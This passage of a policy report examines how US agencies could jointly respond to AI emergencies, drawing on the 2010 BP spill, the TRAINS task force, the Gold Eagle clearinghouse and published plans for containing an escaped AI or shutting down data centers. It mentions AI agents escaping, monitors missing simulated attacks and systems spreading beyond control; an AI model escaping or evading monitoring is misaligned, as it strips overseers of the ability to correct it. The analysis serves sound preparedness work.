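The main criticism of the response is that the government depended on BP for facts and tools. BP answered questions but rarely volunteered information, so officials had to know what to ask. Some independent scientists complained that BP controlled all access to the leak. In June 2010, Chu's team was still struggling to persuade BP to raise its flow estimates and send more ships and oil barriers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy secretary says 'top kill' should have been tried earlier* (2010).

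In the Department of the Interior's *Statement of Secretaries Salazar and Chu on the Permanent Plugging*, Chu and Interior Secretary Ken Salazar later gave a more flattering account, saying that the government had provided "oversight and direction" and crediting scientists from inside and outside government. Some good examples support their account. Garwin suggested collecting oil through two side pipes on the well, which BP later did. The government also pushed BP to put pressure sensors accurate to 2 psi in the capping stack, whereas the old sensor could be off by 400 psi. Hsieh's model depended on the new readings. So did the government's final estimate of the flow, according to the Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011).

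The scientists could also get in the way. Tooms complained that they slowed the work, and some laboratory staff said Chu's advisers made them spend time disproving bad ideas. The commission's drafts conflict over what seems to be the same pressure gauge, which Chu's team requested in June. One staff paper says the gauge made possible the first accurate official estimate, while another suggests it was broken and a waste of a scarce underwater vehicle. Chu's advisers also wanted to reopen a well that turned out to be sound.

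On balance, the advisers probably improved the decisions, particularly by making BP plan for failure. But the well stayed closed on July 15 because of a rule both sides had agreed on beforehand, which gave Hsieh time to test the advisers' conclusion.

### What would carry over to a data center

A frontier developer would be in a similar position to BP. Its engineers know how its systems work, control access to them and can read the records of what a model has done. A handful of officials sent to supervise them could easily end up like the regulators in Houston. The government would need direct access to the developer's records and experts of its own, perhaps from the national laboratories, which now also work on AI. It could also agree with each developer in advance on which warning signs would require a shutdown and how quickly the shutdown would have to happen.

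Rival AI developers might be useful too, as Exxon and Shell were in 2010. But BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest. Industry experts worried about being sued, and one said he rarely saw data that was not already public. These problems would be at least as serious in AI, so it would make sense to settle legal protection and data access before an emergency.

The biggest difference is that the oil came from one well in a known place, where cameras could film it, while an AI system may be able to copy itself to other computers. The spill is therefore a much better guide while the system is still inside its developer's data centers. The equivalent of the flow rate would be the number and locations of running copies, and the government should not rely on the developer alone for that information.

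A data center is easier to reach than a well on the sea floor. Someone could stop an AI running there by cutting the power, but that would also stop everything else running there.

An AI emergency would leave much less time to respond. Chu's team first met BP on May 12, and everyone's roles weren't defined until mid-June. A team assembled from scratch would be far too late for an AI system that can spread in hours. But Hsieh needed only one night, because he already knew the well and had colleagues who could send him data. A standing team that knew each developer's systems might work that fast.

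An AI emergency response would also have a much weaker legal basis. BP could not deny that it had to respond, or that the Coast Guard could give it orders. No federal law seems to make a developer the responsible party for an AI system that escapes, or to name the official who can direct the developer's response. This may not matter if the developer wants to contain the system, as OpenAI did with its own agents in July 2026. But if the developer thinks the danger is exaggerated, a joint command might have to argue about its authority while the system is still running.

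## The agency pairings tried for AI, 2024–2026

The federal government has combined agencies to deal with AI several times, but none of these joint efforts had the kind of authority over developers that the Coast Guard had over BP. The two most relevant are a task force that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and helps fix them.

### The TRAINS task force

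In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says that the institute would chair the group and lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
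- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

They planned to test whether AI models could help with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, attacks on critical infrastructure, and conventional military operations. They would design new tests, assess risks together and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful.

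The task force survived the change of administration two months later, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies. But NIST's page about it, updated that month, lists no reports or test results. Some of the work is probably classified, so the task force may have results it hasn't published. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agencies learned anything together that they would have missed separately.

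TRAINS is also not a joint command. Each agency lends its own experts and equipment, and the announcement mentions no shared budget and no power to direct a response. In an emergency, TRAINS's main value might be that the government's testers already know each other. Energy Secretary Chu's team lacked that advantage in 2010, when its members met BP the day after he called them.

### What the Energy laboratories add

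Testing a model for weapons risks takes knowledge that CAISI mostly lacks. If a model gives detailed instructions for part of a nuclear weapon, for example, someone has to judge whether they would work, and much of the knowledge needed to do that is classified. The Energy Department's weapons scientists have that knowledge, the clearances, and secure computers for running the tests. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten laboratories that joined TRAINS (PNNL, 2024).

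The department has also worked directly with developers. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from ordinary ones, which it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. This kind of cooperation lets a company benefit from classified expertise without the government handing over all the secrets behind it.

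The Genesis Mission gave the department a larger role in AI, but not in AI emergencies. President Trump's November 2025 order gave it 270 days to try to demonstrate the program's shared computing platform on at least one scientific problem. The order covered fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and new materials.

The order is about scientific discovery, so an emergency command would have to interrupt research to examine a dangerous model on the platform.

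### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, made the cyber risk much more urgent. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic reported that the model found a way to forge the certificates browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. An attacker could have used this to create a fake bank website that looked legitimate to customers.

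Anthropic gave defenders early access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The project began with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In the first month, the partners found over 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

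Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. In late May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the company's count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws. The company said the bottleneck was the number of people available to check and report flaws, then design and install patches. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers, who have little time to handle a sudden increase in security reports.

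A joint command might help with this problem, because the government could pay for more people to check and fix software.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't name Mythos, but most of it deals with the kind of threat that Mythos had revealed. It has three main parts:

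- **Federal systems:** CISA had 30 days to issue orders and guidance to speed up the defense of civilian agencies. It was also supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.
- **A clearinghouse for software flaws:** The Treasury Department had 30 days to form it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning so that people didn't duplicate each other's work, check that the flaws were real, and help decide which to patch first.
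- **Early access to models:** The NSA's director would decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners.

The clearinghouse and the early-access program were voluntary for companies, and the order explicitly ruled out using its section on new models to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that this could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

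The order also provided no new money, and Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in 2027. The order told budget officials to look for existing grants, but these were for people developing AI tools to detect flaws. Mythos had already made detection easy, so grants for fixing flaws would probably have been more useful.

Three days later, Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI for national security. It directed the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry protect data centers and advanced AI, for example by sharing information and running joint tests. Together, these agencies might help prevent the theft of model weights, but this memorandum, too, relies on cooperation with companies.

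### How the clearinghouse works

The administration announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline. It may have existed before that, since the White House (2026) said it had already begun taking in reports of flaws and deciding which ones were most important. CISA and Treasury released the Gold Eagle software about a month later. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) and other accounts suggest that the process works roughly like this:

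1. Someone uses AI to find a possible flaw and reports it to Gold Eagle.
2. The software checks the report and looks for duplicates.
3. If the report meets CISA's standards, it opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to tell software makers about flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs it.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.
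5. The clearinghouse sends information about the flaws and patches to software makers, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse for AI cyber threats, can't order companies to fix vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't said which agency would handle daily operations. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) said Treasury would manage the clearinghouse. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers.

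Even Operation Warp Speed, which had clearer leadership, left some vaccine companies unsure who made decisions. A company with an urgent flaw to report could lose time if it doesn't know whom to call.

Companies may also worry about being sued for what they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection, and a senior official said it made Gold Eagle possible, according to The Record. But when Wiley Rein wrote about the clearinghouse, the law was due to expire on September 30, and the firm advised companies to check whether contracts or other rules would protect them instead. A command that depends on companies sharing information voluntarily needs legal protections that last longer than the emergency.

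### What it has delivered

The administration does not seem to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received or how many patches have resulted. At the launch, it also refused to name the participating companies, according to Gold (2026) in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Without this information, we can't tell whether the reporting channel the government set up has made anyone safer.

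The most detailed criticism is in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), for which Cybersecurity Dive interviewed security experts a month after the launch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, doubted that the clearinghouse could coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world would keep looking for flaws wherever they liked. She also said the team at Carnegie Mellon had too few funded analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

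Alex Stamos of Corridor, an AI security company, saw no need for the clearinghouse. Industry groups were already doing similar work, including through projects started by the Linux Foundation and by IBM with Red Hat. Congress had also assigned CISA to coordinate information about flaws, and Stamos thought the government should rebuild that agency instead of creating something new.

His argument about who should lead is strong. Treasury knows the banks, and large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but the department has little experience getting researchers and software makers to work together. It's less clear that industry could do the whole job. The government knows which systems foreign hackers are targeting and can warn hospitals and utilities that aren't part of any industry project. Several of the experts thought sending out this kind of advice would be the clearinghouse's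 most useful role.

A central list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to hackers. In November 2026, a cyber incident hit the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau that tracks money laundering (Federal News Network, *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident*, 2026). Within days, financial regulators were defending their cybersecurity to Congress (Bracken, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, 2026). The bureau is separate from Gold Eagle, but the incident will probably make it harder for Treasury to persuade companies to trust it with their secrets.

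### Are patches a good goal?

Patches have some of the four properties that made vaccine doses a good goal but fall short on others. Gold Eagle hasn't published figures, so Project Glasswing is the best available test.

| Open-source flaws in Anthropic's count | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
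| Patched | 97 | 629 |

People disagree about how many flaws have been patched. Anthropic (2026) reported 629 patches in early November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list. VulnCheck had already noticed a mismatch in September, when Anthropic's total was 421. The list may be slower to update, but a command would need to settle on what counts as patched before it started.

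Both figures also leave out whether anyone installed the patches. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across Britain using a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Counting released patches is like counting vaccine doses in a warehouse, and may be even less informative, because nobody has a full record of which computers run a particular piece of open-source code.

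**Independent checks.** Patching has no equivalent of the FDA. Software makers usually decide for themselves whether a flaw is real and whether their fix works. More than half of the 5,087 reports in Anthropic's count went to maintainers without an outside security firm checking them first. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used cURL software, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

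Stenberg's experience comes from only one project, and outside firms confirmed about 94% of the Glasswing findings they reviewed, though Garrity questioned whether that figure properly accounted for duplicates. Either way, a command that rewarded people for the number of flaws they reported would create a lot of work for volunteers. It would be better to have an outside body, such as GAO, check a sample of the fixes and whether systems still work afterwards, since rushed patches may have caused the outages of November 2026.

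**Lasting progress.** An installed patch normally keeps working, but the list of flaws keeps growing. Between May and November, Anthropic's count of possible flaws rose by almost 15,000 and its count of patches by 532. Many of the possible flaws will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, but the gap is far too large for these to explain it all.

Defenders are also getting less time to fix flaws. Different AI models increasingly find the same ones, so keeping a flaw secret for months no longer works as well. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Hackers can sometimes use AI to turn a new flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March 2026, the security company Mandiant found that attackers had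 a way to exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch arrived.

Even if only half the country's hospitals install an urgent patch, those hospitals are safer from that flaw. But a hospital that fixes nine serious flaws can still be hacked through a tenth, so it matters a great deal which flaws people fix first. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", and CISA has told federal agencies to concentrate on flaws that attackers are likely to use.

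Patching is one of the more measurable parts of an AI emergency response. A better goal than the number of patches would be the share of essential organizations that installed the most urgent fixes within a few days and kept their systems running. The government would need those organizations to report what they had installed, and most currently have no duty to do so.

### Should an intelligence agency assess AI models?

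The June order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models. The NSA was a reasonable choice because it has some of the government's best hackers and knows how foreign states attack American networks. It can also keep its tests secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them and avoids giving attackers a list of useful techniques.

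The main objection is that the NSA spies on foreign computers and can break into them through some of the same flaws it would be asked to help fix. The WannaCry attackers reportedly used a hacking tool that leaked from the NSA. The agency could therefore be tempted to keep for itself the flaws that a powerful model finds.

The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which wants to use advanced AI. In a June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff. A department eager to use a model may not be the best judge of whether it's safe to release, although it has a strong interest in keeping the model away from foreign rivals.

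Secrecy is another problem, because outside scientists can't check a classified test and a developer may find it hard to challenge the result. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers but doesn't require it. Developers may also be reluctant to give a spy agency early access to their most valuable product, and they can decline because the program is voluntary.

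Finally, the NSA's assessment covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify.

The NSA should probably run the cyber tests, because no civilian agency has the same experience, but someone else should have a say in the final decision. CAISI already leads TRAINS and could combine the NSA's results with the Energy laboratories' tests for weapons risks, then publish a summary that leaves out the dangerous details. The order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. The government has since put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a further move toward intelligence leadership.

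### Possible pairs

No pair of departments has everything an AI emergency command would need. The table covers four plausible combinations, including the one behind Gold Eagle.

| Pair | Science | Operations | Money | Legal power | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce with Energy | CAISI's model testers and the laboratories' weapons scientists | Secure sites and supercomputers | Energy's laboratory budgets, mostly committed to other work | Export controls on chips and technology | People trained to respond to cyber attacks, and clear authority over a developer's data center |
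| Commerce with Defense | CAISI's model testers and the NSA's cyber experts | Military planners, contracting staff and Cyber Command | Defense's large budget | Export controls and priority orders under the Defense Production Act | Close ties to hospitals and utilities, and broad authority to act inside the United States |
| Homeland Security with Defense | Cyber experts at CISA and the NSA | CISA's contacts with infrastructure companies, plus military planners | Defense's large budget | CISA can order civilian agencies to patch, and has CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* for receiving reports of flaws | Specialists in testing AI models, and power to make private companies patch |
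| Treasury with the NSA and CISA | The NSA's tests of cyber abilities | CISA's reporting system and Treasury's contacts with banks | No dedicated funding for the clearinghouse | Financial sanctions, supervision of national banks, and CISA's orders to civilian agencies | A leader experienced in fixing software flaws, and expertise in biological and nuclear risks |

Commerce and Energy would be the best pair for examining a dangerous model that its developer had agreed to share. Homeland Security and Defense would be a better pair for responding to a wave of AI-enabled cyber attacks, provided that CISA gets enough staff. Defense could supply money and contracting staff to pay for fixes, much as it bought vaccines for HHS.

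Legal power is the hardest thing to get by pairing agencies. The FBI can seize equipment with a court's approval, but the FBI is part of the Justice Department, which isn't in any of the four pairs. Export controls might give Commerce more influence than they appear to. In June 2026, the government used them to make Anthropic temporarily suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

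## The plans for containment and compute shutdown

Whichever departments formed the joint command, someone would have to tell them what to deliver. For a loss of control, the published plans describe two options, which they don't always distinguish. Containment means stopping one AI system from acting or spreading while other systems keep running. A compute shutdown means turning off or isolating data centers so that no AI system of a certain kind can run on them.

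### What the plans propose

Wasil and colleagues set out an early plan in 2024, and several others have followed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments and developers would respond and looks for gaps. It comes from RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is a playbook written for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI models. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) concentrates on what to do once control is gone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) covers China, which has probably done more than any other country to fit AI into its general disaster planning.

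| Plan | Emergency | Main steps | Who would act | What it finds missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | An escaped system, stolen weights or biological weapons | Agree on triggers and hold drills, then halt development and secure the weights | A new preparedness office, the president and security advisers | Hotlines with trained staff, clear roles for agencies and plans for specific scenarios |
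| Somani and colleagues, July 2025 | An autonomous AI that human oversight fails to restrain | Detect, escalate, contain | Mainly developers, with governments setting criteria and reporting rules | A shared definition and a threshold for starting an emergency response |
| CNAS, November 2025 | Cyber weapons, biological weapons and malfunctions | Update CISA's response playbooks, run exercises, review every incident | CAISI as lead, with CISA, the White House and AI companies | Working links between the people who would have to respond together |
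| Stix and colleagues, November 2025 | Loss of control, from minor harm to extinction | Limit where AI systems work, what they can reach and what they may do | Policymakers and organizations that use AI | An agreed definition and emergency plans that are easy to put into effect |
| Gruetzemacher, May 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Contain the system, remove the threat, recover | Automatic switches at first, then officials up to the highest level | Methods for detecting and confirming an incident, and international coordination |
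| Zhang and colleagues, June 2026 | An AI disaster on the scale of a major natural disaster | Prevent, monitor, respond, recover | AI companies under Chinese regulators | Compulsory testing for catastrophic risks |

Most of these plans are about prevention. Zhang and colleagues, for example, say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. Only Gruetzemacher describes in any detail how people would cut off a system that is already loose, and he says his framework needs much more work before anyone could use it. None of the plans seems to propose a number that a command could use to determine when it had finished.

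China's planning is more formal than America's. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and a national standards committee has issued guidance for AI services that sets four levels of severity. The US National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI when Wasil and colleagues wrote. But Zhang and colleagues report that China's rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, so they may not be much more useful than America's planning against an escaped system.

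### Degrees of loss of control

A command would first need to know how serious the problem was. Stix and colleagues took 12 scenarios from earlier research and scored each on severity, meaning how many people it would hurt and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. They ended up with three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. It falls below the level of economic damage that the Department of Homeland Security uses to identify a national-level event.
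- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can still contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A joint command would matter mostly for the degree between a deviation, which developers can deal with themselves, and strict loss of control, which would leave a command nothing to do. The hard part would be noticing when a deviation was turning into something worse, since nobody can be sure how persistent a problem is until they have tried to stop it.

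A law that activated a command after a "loss of control" could apply almost every week or almost never, depending on how it defined the term. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it so broadly that it seems to include any AI system that acts against its instructions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopted, covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably meet the first definition but not the second.

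Gruetzemacher also separates accidental from adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, for example, many AI systems might react to each other faster than people could follow, as trading programs have in sudden stock market crashes. He would handle accidental incidents with circuit breakers, which automatically stop activity when it passes a set limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already use similar devices.

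In an adversarial incident, the AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For such incidents, he proposes that officials take increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they confirm that it has worked.

This distinction affects when a command would be useful. Someone has to install the circuit breakers beforehand, and once they trip, the main decision left is when to restart. Adversarial incidents, by contrast, need people with the authority to make a series of costly decisions quickly. But Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how responders would tell the two kinds of incident apart while one was happening, and a quick reset could be disastrous if they mistook an adversarial incident for the other kind.

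### Containing one system

No plan gives a complete checklist for containment. Combining the plans with the companies' own procedures suggests six steps:

1. **Detect.** The developer's monitoring, an employee or a victim notices that a system is acting outside its limits.
2. **Decide.** Someone judges whether the alarm is real and whether to stop the system.
3. **Notify operators.** Responders call the developer's engineers and any other company whose computers the system is using.
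4. **Cut access or power.** Operators pause the system, cancel its passwords and other credentials, and disconnect the machines it runs on. They turn the machines off if nothing else works.
5. **Verify.** People who did not run the response check that no copy is still active.
6. **Restore.** Operators bring the machines back in a limited "safe mode" before returning them to normal use.

Detection is already unreliable. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks specially for the test, so its monitoring might do better against clumsier misbehavior, but a command would not want to rely on that.

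The government would usually hear about a problem after the developer. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's new law will allow 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice allows two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. At the federal level, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. These deadlines may help officials learn from incidents, but they are too long for a command that has to act within hours. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing government inspectors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. Inspectors would probably give earlier warning than any reporting deadline.

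OpenAI has a sensible rule for the second step. When its monitoring raises an alarm, responders have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios reported. OpenAI can accept mistaken pauses because they interrupt only its own work. A federal official with the power to turn off other companies' data centers would eventually cause enormous damage by following the same rule.

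Senior officials may also want to know more before they decide. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises on advanced AI, participants played the president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. It makes sense to establish that before retaliating against another country, but a developer can pause its own system without knowing why it misbehaved. An emergency plan should keep the two decisions separate so that the first few hours of containment don't depend on an intelligence assessment.

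The fourth step is easiest when the AI system is still running where it should be. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order works even if the agent tries to get around it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it applies to agents running on systems that the customer manages. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

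Gruetzemacher insists that responders must remove the threat completely before lifting any restrictions, since otherwise they would face the same emergency again. Responders may be tempted to skip verifying that the threat is gone, because everything looks calm once the system has stopped, so the people who verify should not be the ones under pressure to get the company running again.

Containment is much less effective against theft. If a foreign government is running stolen weights in its own data center, an American command has no operator it can call to shut them down.

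### Shutting down data centers

Gruetzemacher uses the word "containment" for everything from pausing one system to turning off the electricity. His three classes of response show where the cost starts to climb:

- **Class 0** affects no more than a single data center.
- **Class 1** shuts down groups of data centers, disrupts networks or disables robots.
- **Class 2** is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power and factories.

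The first class is containment in the narrower sense. Gruetzemacher expects a big gap between it and the next class, because a system that has spread beyond one data center has probably reached many. If he's right, a medium-sized shutdown would rarely be an option, and a command would usually have to choose between a measure that might be too small and one that would disrupt a large part of the economy.

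A shutdown would go through the same six steps as containment, but almost all of them would be harder. Detection means finding evidence that the system has spread, or that nobody can say where it is. The decision moves from a company's security team to the president. Gruetzemacher would order a shutdown only when the incident had caused roughly as much damage as the shutdown itself would. This principle is reasonable, but it could make officials wait too long, because most of the harm from a spreading system may come at the end. He also wants very high confidence before the most drastic measures, and admits that officials may not get it quickly.

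To notify operators, the command would need a list of them. Because no US agency can verify where the most powerful chips are, the command would have to build the list during the emergency from company records and sales data. Some of the data centers would be in other countries, whose governments might disagree about the danger. CNAS recommends working with foreign governments, including hostile ones, on incident response in advance.

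The next step would be to shut down the computers running the AI. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch would turn one off. Data centers also have batteries and generators, so cutting grid power wouldn't stop them immediately, and the command would need the operators' help. In 2024, CNAS proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid license, which an authority could withdraw in an emergency. That might eventually make a shutdown much faster, but CNAS says that today's versions of the technology need hardening and that countries would have to agree to put it in every advanced chip. Withdrawing licenses also wouldn't stop chips already installed without the technology.

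Verifying the shutdown would be a very large inspection job. Restoring compute would also take careful planning, and hospitals and power companies would presumably come first and AI training last.

Some people have considered even more extreme measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, examined three that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice, against a system that had spread around the world:

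- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. The effect on real data centers is very uncertain, since ordinary building materials block much of the pulse. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.
- **A worldwide internet shutdown** would slow the system's spread but would also cut off essential services. It probably wouldn't be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes.
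- **Specialized AI tools** could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. Nobody has shown that these would work, and they might get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concluded that none of the three is likely to be reliable. This is a strong argument for prevention, but it leaves open whether a national compute shutdown would work, because he deliberately left out more local measures such as cutting power to data centers.

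### What a shutdown would cost

Gruetzemacher describes the potential harm only in general terms. If digital infrastructure were down for days, supplies of food and medicine could fail, and a long power cut could stop the equipment that keeps some patients alive. He doesn't estimate the effects on hospitals or banks, and the other plans contain even less detail.

In two earlier cases, companies shut down systems to contain a cyberattack, and the shutdowns caused much of the harm. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the East Coast. The company closed the pipeline as a precaution, and within days many gas stations in the Southeast had run out. In February 2024, a cyberattack led Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, to disconnect its systems. Pharmacies had trouble filling prescriptions, and hospitals and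 doctors across the country went unpaid for weeks.

The damage from a compute shutdown would depend largely on how well the command could separate AI from other computing. Turning off only the chips used to train new models would mostly hurt AI companies. Turning off the chips that run existing models would also stop customer service, programming tools and anything else that businesses ran on AI. If operators had to shut down whole data centers, they could take down ordinary cloud services too. A hospital could then lose access to patient records, and a bank could lose the ability to process payments, even if neither had used the dangerous model.

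A hospital that can work from paper records for a day may not manage it for a week, so the length of the shutdown matters as much as its size. The last two steps conflict because careful verification takes time, and every extra day makes restoration more urgent.

Gruetzemacher also wants governments to prepare for shutdowns in advance, for example by securing food supplies and backup power, so that a shutdown would do less harm and leaders would be more willing to order one. This is one of the more persuasive ideas in the plans, since the same preparations would help after a hurricane or a cyberattack, and people could support them without believing in runaway AI. The work would have to be done in the years before an emergency, so a temporary command couldn't do it.

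### Who could order the power off

No federal law clearly lets the government shut down a private data center because of an AI system running there, though several older laws come close.

**Emergency powers over communications.** Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close any "facility or station for wire communication" during a war or threat of war. A national emergency is enough for radio. The government must pay the owners fair compensation.

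Lawyers disagree about how Section 706 of the Communications Act applies to the internet. One side can argue that it lets a president disconnect a data center from the network, and perhaps close it, because the Act's definition of wire communication includes the equipment and services used to send signals by cable. The other side can reply that a data center mainly computes, that Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs, and that such a drastic power needs clearer wording in the statute. The same argument came up in 2010, when critics of a Senate cybersecurity bill said it would create an "internet kill switch". Its sponsors answered that Section 706 already gave the president broader powers and that their bill would limit them.

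The condition about war is a bigger obstacle in an AI emergency. A foreign attack that used AI might qualify, but the accidental escape of an American company's AI system would be much harder to describe as a threat of war.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions and property after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and the property must involve some foreign interest. The law would therefore be useful if a foreign state had stolen model weights and was renting American computers to run them. President Trump relied on it in January 2021 when he ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers.

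The law fits a domestic escape badly. Government lawyers could argue that a data center with foreign customers or investors involves a foreign interest, but they would still have to show a foreign threat. The law also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because they thought this exemption probably applied. A company could try the same argument for model weights, since they are numbers in a file, but the government would say that they work more like a machine than a book.

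The Energy Secretary can also give emergency orders to electricity companies, but that power exists to keep the grid working, and using it to cut off a customer for an unrelated reason would stretch that authority. The president could instead act without a specific law and hope that companies complied. President Truman tried that in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills during a strike dispute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him after the government had held the mills for about eight weeks. A shutdown lasting a few days might be over before the courts decided whether it was legal, but a company that expected to win in court could refuse to comply.

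Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 to fill this gap. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a new power to order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It had not become law by early August. A supporter quoted in a press release from Lieu's office said that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their own most powerful systems.

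TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reported that the department could act after a loss of control, or after a model's unintended conduct had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill's text, published by Ted Lieu's office as *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also lists milder measures, such as limiting a model's compute, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. It mentions the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These features are useful because an official whose only choice is a full shutdown may well do nothing.

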